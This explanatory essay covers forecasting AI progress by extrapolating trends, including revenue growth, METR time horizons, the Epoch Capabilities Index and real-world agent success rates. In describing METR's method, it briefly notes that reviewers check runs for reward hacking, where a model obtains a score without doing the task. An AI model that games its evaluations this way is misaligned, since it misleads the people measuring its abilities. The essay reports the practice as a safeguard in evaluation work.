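# Extrapolating Trends and Opposing Forces in AI Capability and Safety Investment

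## What does it mean to extrapolate a trend that other forces oppose?

Extrapolation forecasts a quantity by finding a rule that fits its past record and extending that rule beyond the data. The method is old, easy to use and better than it looks. An essay on forecasting by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, ranks it with historical analogy as one of the two most basic ways to study the future, and adds that journalists using simple extrapolation have often beaten skilled scientists and engineers. Experts tend to discount inventions that they cannot yet see how to make. Extrapolation can fail because a trend depends on the balance between the causes of growth and the causes that oppose it, and that balance can change as soon as the data end.

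AI forecasters extrapolate trends in several quantities. Capital spending is the money companies put into lasting equipment, mostly chips and data centres. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin puts it at perhaps $600 billion for 2026. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability. Safety spending is the money, computing power and labour that go into preventing harm from AI, and estimates vary with what people count.

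Some of these series deserve more trust than others. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compute has predictive value because it follows hardware economics, and investment does because people have money at stake. The review is more critical of benchmarks. Leading ones often saturate within two years of release, which means the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better.

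### Trends and tendencies

A trend is a pattern of change in a measured quantity. A tendency is a cause that pushes a quantity in one direction and would move it that way if nothing opposed it. A countertendency pushes the opposite way and may slow, stop or reverse the trend.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that scientists should state all causal laws as laws of tendency. If a one-ton force pulls upward on a three-ton body, the body doesn't move, but the pull still has its full effect. The body now presses down on a scale with only two tons, and just over two tons of extra lift will raise it. Mill disliked talk of exceptions for the same reason. A balloon that doesn't fall is not an exception to gravity, which acts on it as on everything else. The air holds the balloon up, and air also slows every falling stone.

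A forecaster can't tell from a flat series alone whether it has no strong causes behind it or two very strong ones that happen to cancel. The difference matters because, in the second case, the series can move sharply once one of the causes weakens. Mill saw that separate causes can't be inferred from their combined effect, so he proposed establishing the law of each cause on its own and then calculating the joint effect.

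The philosopher of science Karl Popper criticized treating trends as laws. Unlike a law, which covers every case of its kind, a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a trend may change or reverse when the conditions that produced it change, so a trend alone cannot support a prediction. Popper's example, extracted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is the accumulation of machinery and other means of production. Marx saw this trend as a law, but hardly anyone would expect it to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. Popper advised continually trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear.

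Popper accused Mill, among others, of this mistake. The charge has some force against Mill's belief in a general historical movement towards "a better and happier state", which Mill called a tendency but is really a trend. It has little force against his account of causes, in which any cause can meet an opposing one, so the two philosophers' ideas are more useful together than Popper's polemic suggests.

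Popper also separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Societies are none of these. They also learn, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so a technology that consists largely of discoveries is hard to forecast.

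The sociologist Eric Dunning, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, thought that Popper had proved less than he claimed. By Popper's own reasoning, a forecaster may extend a trend if there is reason to believe that the conditions maintaining it will last. Dunning also argued that someone might foresee the forms of knowledge without foreseeing its contents. AI offers a loose parallel. In late 2025 many commentators thought that useful AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would require some new kind of learning. Capable agents arrived that winter without it, and the best explanation Wiblin could find was more data, computing power and use of existing training methods. A person who had extended the curve would have forecast well without knowing how the next step would work.

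Popper says in the extracts that the conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends, so Dunning's other complaint, that Popper forgot that one trend can maintain another, is unfair. In AI, these conditions usually are trends. Training compute grows because capital spending grows, and capital spending grows partly because revenue does, so a forecast of compute implicitly includes a forecast of revenue. It is more honest to make a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if a named condition holds. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to give governments this kind of forecast, showing how expected dates change under different levels of investment, or with and without a diplomatic agreement.

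### The arithmetic of constant-percentage growth

Many AI series have grown, for a while at least, by a roughly constant percentage a year. The larger the quantity, the more each year adds. If x0 is the starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double), then

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

and

d = ln 2 / g

where ln 2 is about 0.693 and g is the continuous growth rate, the rate that compounds at every instant. To get g from an ordinary annual figure, take the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Suppose a company's safety budget is $10 million and grows 41% a year. The yearly multiple is 1.41, g is about 0.34, and d comes to two years. After six years the budget has doubled three times, to $80 million.

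Taking logarithms of the first formula gives

log x(t) = log x0 + (log 2 / d) · t

which is the equation of a straight line, with a slope that depends only on the doubling time. This is why forecasters plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100) instead of equal amounts. Steady growth becomes a straight line, and a change in the growth rate becomes a bend that the eye can catch.

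The logarithmic scale makes every doubling look alike, although each one takes twice as much additional money, chips or people as the one before. The imaginary safety budget needs an extra $10 million in its first two years and an extra $40 million in its last two. Extending the line doesn't show where that $40 million will come from.

### What bends the line

Countertendencies come in three kinds: limits, rival forces and reactions. Each affects the data differently, so a forecaster who confuses them will look for the wrong warning signs.

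A limit slows growth more as the quantity approaches it. For example, bacteria multiply until they run out of a nutrient, and a product spreads until everyone who wants it has it. The simplest model, the logistic curve, replaces the constant growth rate g with g · (1 − x/K), where x is the quantity and K is its ceiling. When x is 1% of K, the growth rate is still 99% of g. At 10% of K it is 90% of g, and it falls to half of g only when x reaches half of K. Even a careful fit to early data therefore gives almost no information about the ceiling.

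Rival forces act throughout a trend, so the record already reflects them. Suppose that demand alone would raise a company's revenue by 60% a year, but falling prices reduce that growth by 20 percentage points, to 40%. A forecaster who extends the 40% trend and then subtracts another 20 points for falling prices counts them twice. The forecast can still go wrong if the relative strength of the forces changes. Wiblin reports that the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. Yet the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and mid-2026, even though better chips kept arriving, which should make old ones cheaper. Wiblin attributes the rise to demand for AI agents growing faster than the supply of chips.

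Leaving out an opposing force can ruin a forecast even when the trend continues. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because population was growing so fast. The essay *Generalizing from One Trend* recounts that population then grew by more than Ehrlich had thought survivable. Food production also grew, and the average person ended up eating more.

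Reactions are countertendencies that the trend itself provokes. The Hudson Institute essay expected world population growth to level off mainly because richer, more urban and more literate people would choose to have fewer children, with famine, pollution and scarce resources playing only a small part. On this view, growth brings about the changes that slow it. In AI, more than 1,350 employees of leading developers have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of development. Such reactions, whether or not they have much effect, are hard to model. Mill's method of adding up causes works best when the causes are independent, but the strength of a reaction depends on the trend, on who notices it and on how long they take to act. A published forecast can also provoke a reaction. If people act on its warning and the danger recedes, the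 forecast was a self-defeating prediction, meaning that it made its own outcome less likely.

Some forces reinforce a trend instead of opposing it. In AI the obvious one is a loop in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power, and the computing power is used to make better models. *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter by You and Bye (2026), gives figures that show how far this can push revenue above a cautious forecast. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and grew 3.1-fold that year. At that rate it would have reached about $40 billion by August 2026. The actual figure was $105 billion. The loop need not explain all of the gap, since a new product can also win customers quickly, but a forecaster who allowed only for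 a slowdown would have missed the acceleration.

### One company against the world economy

Anthropic's revenue clearly illustrates the problem. In a recording of 3 July 2026, Wiblin said that it had grown over the previous five and a half months fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. By May the run rate (one month's revenue times twelve) was $47 billion. He said that if the trend were extended "naively", Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's current economic output in early 2028.

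World output is about $120 trillion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). Growth of 85-fold a year means doubling in just under two months. At that rate, $47 billion would grow to $120 trillion in a little over eleven doublings, or about 21 months, reaching it in February 2028. If the world economy grew by 4% a year in the meantime, the date would be less than a week later.

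Wiblin did not offer this as a forecast and warned that the averages covered very short periods. World output normally grows by a few percent a year, and that trend and Anthropic's cannot both continue for long in anything like the present economy. This is true even though revenue and output are different measures, since revenue counts the full price of every sale and output counts only the value added at each stage of production.

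Nothing in the sum gives the date of the bend. Other growth rates from the same industry, extended just as naively, put the crossing years apart:

| Growth rate extended | Starting point | Doubling time | Revenue equals $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 85-fold a year (Wiblin) | $47 billion, May 2026 | just under 2 months | early 2028 |
| Both companies, 7.5-fold, the 2026 pace (You and Bye) | $105 billion, August 2026 | about 4 months | early 2030 |
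| Both companies, 4.7-fold, the 2025 pace | $105 billion, August 2026 | about 5 months | early 2031 |
| Both companies, 3-fold | $105 billion, August 2026 | between 7 and 8 months | around the start of 2033 |

Anthropic's growth slowed almost at once. On the 85-fold trend, its run rate would have reached roughly $100 billion by the end of July. It reportedly reached $65 billion, which is still four- to sevenfold growth a year. You and Bye caution against taking such short-run calculations literally, because the reported dates and amounts are imprecise. The companies also account for sales through cloud platforms differently, with Anthropic counting the customer's full payment and OpenAI counting only its own share.

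Knowing the ceiling would not have helped much in predicting the slowdown. Fortune relays a report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would earn if it captured every possible sale, exceeds $30 trillion. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to set that number high. Even so, the 85-fold line passes $30 trillion less than four months before it passes world output. On a logistic curve with a $30 trillion ceiling, revenue of $65 billion would have slowed growth by only about 0.2%, which is too little to detect, so if the slowdown was real, a much nearer constraint caused it.

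You and Bye suggest one reason AI revenue growth might slow. Coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, and the resulting surge of new customers is temporary. Something similar happened after the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this view, long-run growth is made up of successive S-curves, each one slow, then fast, then slow again. When overall growth slows depends on how many more curves lie ahead, which nobody can work out from the revenue figures. You and Bye also leave open the possibility that AI revenue keeps growing and the world economy changes beyond recognition. If revenue continues to triple each year, they estimate that one or the other must happen within about six years.

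## How do forecasters extend past AI progress into the future?

To project what AI will be able to do, forecasters need a measure of capability that stays useful for years, but most benchmarks don't last that long. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can forecast how the AI systems of 2035 will score, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. Forecasters get around this in two main ways. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. Epoch AI links many benchmarks statistically, so that old and new ones share a scale.

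### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed setting the time horizon at a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with a collection of tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be a single piece of work with a clear goal that a program can check. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

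METR then pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

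METR then connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work step by step, and runs the model six times on every task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task, and correct the results.

METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task, and fits a logistic curve to them. If t is the human time, the predicted chance of success can be written

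p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b · log2 t))

where a reflects how capable the model is and b how sharply its success falls with each doubling of task length. The chance is 50% where a − b · log2 t equals zero, so

log2 h50 = a / b

and, by the same algebra,

log2 h80 = (a − ln 4) / b

where h50 and h80 are the 50% and 80% horizons. The ratio between them depends only on b. A model whose success fades slowly as tasks get longer has a small b, and its two horizons lie far apart.

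Time horizons at different reliability levels can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a b of about 0.4, and on the same curve the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

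A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

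METR makes its forecast with a second fit, regressing the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date and calculating the doubling time from the slope. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on models released up to March 2025, but both fit much worse. It rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

### Doubling times since 2019

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. That 1,500-fold increase is ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every just under seven months.

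In January 2026 METR revised the measure. It expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, and re-measured 14 models. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old scores for the earliest models | 3.6-fold |
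| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The middle row covers the same period and mostly the same models, but changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The starting year matters even more, because starting in 2024 instead of 2019 raises the estimated growth from less than fourfold to 17-fold a year. Forecasters who choose a starting year therefore have to judge whether the pace has changed.

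Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the series with its newest measurements on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

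A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. The LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same rate after the January revision. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable part of compute spending, presumably because that share could not keep rising as fast afterward. No slowdown had appeared by November.

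### A projection from twelve hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Projecting that horizon a year ahead means multiplying it by 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The multiplier is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months, and 10.8 for three and a half months.

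| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 39 hours | 217 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 96 hours | 528 hours |
| 3.5 months | 54 hours | 129 hours | 711 hours |

The middle column's estimates for February 2027 range from one working week to a little over three. The uncertainty about the starting point is four times as large as this disagreement about the pace of progress. The top of METR's interval is 13 times the bottom, which equals 15 months of progress if the doubling time is four months. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model helps, because the line averages out some of the noise in individual measurements. Errors in the slope remain, and they grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

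GPT-6 Astra, released in September, allows an early check of these projections. For seven months after Opus 4.6, the seven-month trend projects a time horizon of 24 hours, the four-month trend 40 hours and the fastest trend 48 hours. Astra's measured horizon of "about a week" matches the four-month trend if it means a 40-hour working week. The seven-month trend now looks too slow, although "about a week" is imprecise and METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

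### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

METR needs its own tasks and its own human times. The ECI uses test results that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model m has a capability C_m, that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, so that models pass quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them.

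Two models can be compared without taking the same test if other models link their tests. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and models B and C have both taken a hard one. B's scores link the two tests, so A and C can be compared. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores. Adding one to every capability and every difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and changing the slopes can offset any stretching of the scale. They therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the public index.

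The fit doesn't use dates or computing power, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the results against time, the best models rose along a nearly straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, if the best model scored 50% this year on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4, its successors would score 90% next year and 99% the year after, which is why a single benchmark is useful for such a short time.

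To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's horizons and found

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under this formula, an increase of 0.55 units a year corresponds to 7.6-fold annual growth in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months. Extending the trend for three years gives a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

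Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive, mainly because it ignores what drives the trend. Growth in training compute may slow, which would slow capability growth, or AI may speed up AI research. They also tested the method with a cutoff date chosen to make it look bad. They used only data from before September 2024, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting forecast was only slightly too low.

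More recent figures are in points of the public index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index has grown 16.4 points a year since August 2025. (Anthropic's version, AECI, has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, according to the METR study described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.) *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because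 forecasters derived the rule from METR's own data.

The link does let forecasters estimate a horizon before METR has measured it. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used combined benchmark scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A month later METR added an early version of the model to its chart, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the critic Gary Marcus, gives the new record as 16 hours. The match is only weak evidence that the prediction was accurate, because METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

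A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the ECI predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The score depends on the choice of tests too, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection that applies to both measures. He argues that "improving exponentially" means little without an interval scale, where each additional unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. An ECI point has a fixed statistical meaning and an hour has a fixed length, but neither fact shows that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big a step as going from one-week to two-week tasks. Lewis is right, and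 this rules out many loose statements about how fast AI is "really" improving. The objection does not apply to forecasts of a measurable event, such as success on half of a stated set of 100-hour tasks.

### Too few hard tasks

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both easier and harder than that point. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its success rate would drop, and the upper end of the interval rose to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

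The January revision was meant to help with this. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and for Opus 4.5 it lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement lasted only weeks, until the next generation of models.

Marcus replied to the alarm over Mythos that the model had reached the chart's upper limit only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar. At 80% or 95%, there were still plenty of tasks it could not do reliably enough. The 80% threshold is useful to forecasters because a strong model's 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks. METR has many of these, so it should be able to measure the 80% trend for longer. Naam estimates that Mythos's 80% horizon is about four hours.

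Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. To get a curve at all, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. They checked how much this assumption affected the results, but the upper part of such a curve is a guess.

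METR added much longer tasks in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in another study, paying three people to attempt a single 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some of them would fail.

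That other study tried a measure with no upper limit on difficulty. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Forecasters can't yet do much with one round of results on one contest, but the method won't run out of hard tasks as long as the contest record can be improved.

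### Whose hours are they?

The vertical axis of METR's chart is human time, so any errors in timing the humans carry over to the chart. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample, drawn from its researchers' own peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The human times are also open to doubt because METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who found a task too hard. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, and estimates the other 26.

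METR says its estimates of how long tasks take people are probably too high, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every task really takes a well-informed expert a tenth of the recorded time, every model's horizon is ten times too long. Correcting this lowers the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same and any given milestone arrives log2 10, or about 3.3, doublings later. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about 13 months. On this assumption, Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because the chart still shows the right growth rate.

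The error would distort the forecast more if it grew with the length of the task, as it may well do. Someone who knows a large program well might save a few minutes on a quick fix and several days on a month's work. The measured horizon would then grow faster than the true one, and no single correction would fix the forecast. METR would need human times for long tasks from people who know the material, which it mostly lacks.

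### Tidy tasks and messy work

A task that a program can score has to be unusually tidy. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: METR's tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. Lee adds that at work the task may be unclear, goals shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

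METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so forecasters can't simply apply a forecast for software to, say, management.

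The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the tasks and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show. If that explains the gap, trends on checkable tasks are a poor guide to progress on tasks that need judgment until someone finds a way to train models in it.

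### Benchmark horizons against real work at OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, arguments about tidy tasks rested on little workplace data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then reported success rates for jobs that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each job succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the jobs by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs needed at least one human intervention.

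OpenAI published a sequel, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that model's card 13 October.

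Naam used these figures to test the extrapolations. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters using ECI scores would infer 80% horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure in AI's favour, raising it to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He also grants that the human times behind METR's tasks may be up to ten times what a specialist would need. Dividing those times by ten would cut the gaps to about threefold and fourfold, so this known weakness in the human times could explain most, but not all, of the discrepancy.

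A constant 33-fold gap would delay what the forecasts predict by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up such differences. He therefore puts more weight on a second finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the real horizon is growing more slowly, the gap will keep widening.

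OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check if we assume that every job in a group has the group's middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale) and draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
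| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A curve drawn through only two points is fragile, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest jobs used to draw it. Still, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, which supports Naam. The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. At 50%, the best benchmark horizon was about 14 times the workplace horizon in early spring (12 hours against 50 minutes) and about 18 times in the autumn (40 hours against a little over two). The data are too rough for that difference to mean much, so Naam's claim that the gap is growing fast depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

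The two thresholds can behave differently because the jobs vary in kind as well as length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If agents usually fail at more than a fifth of all jobs because of their kind, however short they are, the overall success rate can't reach 80% at any length. Better performance on long jobs will then raise the 50% horizon but barely change the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is the relevant one for an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it, and Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate AI's abilities for that purpose. The 50% horizon is more informative about how quickly agents are taking on longer work.

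Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. This complicates both readings, because the figures overstate progress if researchers have learned to avoid requests the agents are likely to fail, and understate it if they now delegate harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids the problem by giving every model a fixed set of tasks, but this makes its test less realistic.

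Responses to Naam have partly reflected people's existing views. Richard Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology and prefers market indicators, used Naam's comparison in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's series and the ECI to very short timelines. The people whose forecasts Naam criticises had already conceded much of his point. METR has long warned that eight-hour horizons don't mean automated jobs, and Naam notes that the *AI 2027* team also expected a large gap between benchmark times and real ones. But they had not quantified that gap. A growth rate for real work is even harder to establish, since Google has published data for only one period, and OpenAI's series covers less than a year and includes a change of method.

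## How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

METR's time horizons go back about seven years and OpenAI's record of delegated jobs goes back less than one, so METR's series should support a longer forecast. How much longer depends on how noisy a series is and whether its errors build up. AI's record is too short to settle that, but older technologies have decades of data, so a researcher can make a forecast using only the data up to some past year and check it against what came next.

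### Forecast errors in 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of products as different as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They started with 66 series, chosen mainly because the data were available, and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

Their model treats y, the logarithm of cost, as a random walk with drift:

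y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Each shock is permanent, so if a new factory makes solar panels unexpectedly cheap one year, every later year starts from the lower price. The more familiar method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each year's distance from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

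To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last m yearly changes, which requires m + 1 years of data. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and their variances add up to K²τ. The estimate of μ will also be somewhat wrong, with a variance of K²/m. Multiplying μ by τ multiplies that variance by τ². So

error variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

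In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years. With m yearly changes, this multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 for six changes.

| Years ahead (m = 6) | Multiplier of K², K known | Multiplier, K estimated | Typical error for solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.4-fold |
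| 6 | 12 | 20 | 1.7-fold |

The last column gives one standard deviation, assuming K is known to be 0.15, the value for solar panels. Solar costs fell by about 10% a year, or by a factor of about 1.8 over six years. An error of a factor of 1.7 in either direction is nearly as large as that change.

The two terms in the formula are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the past data, m. At shorter horizons most of the error comes from new shocks, and at longer ones most comes from error in the estimated slope.

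Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted, but squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a version of the model that includes such runs fits well. Forecasts improved as the number of yearly changes used grew to 16, about the most that enough of the series could support.

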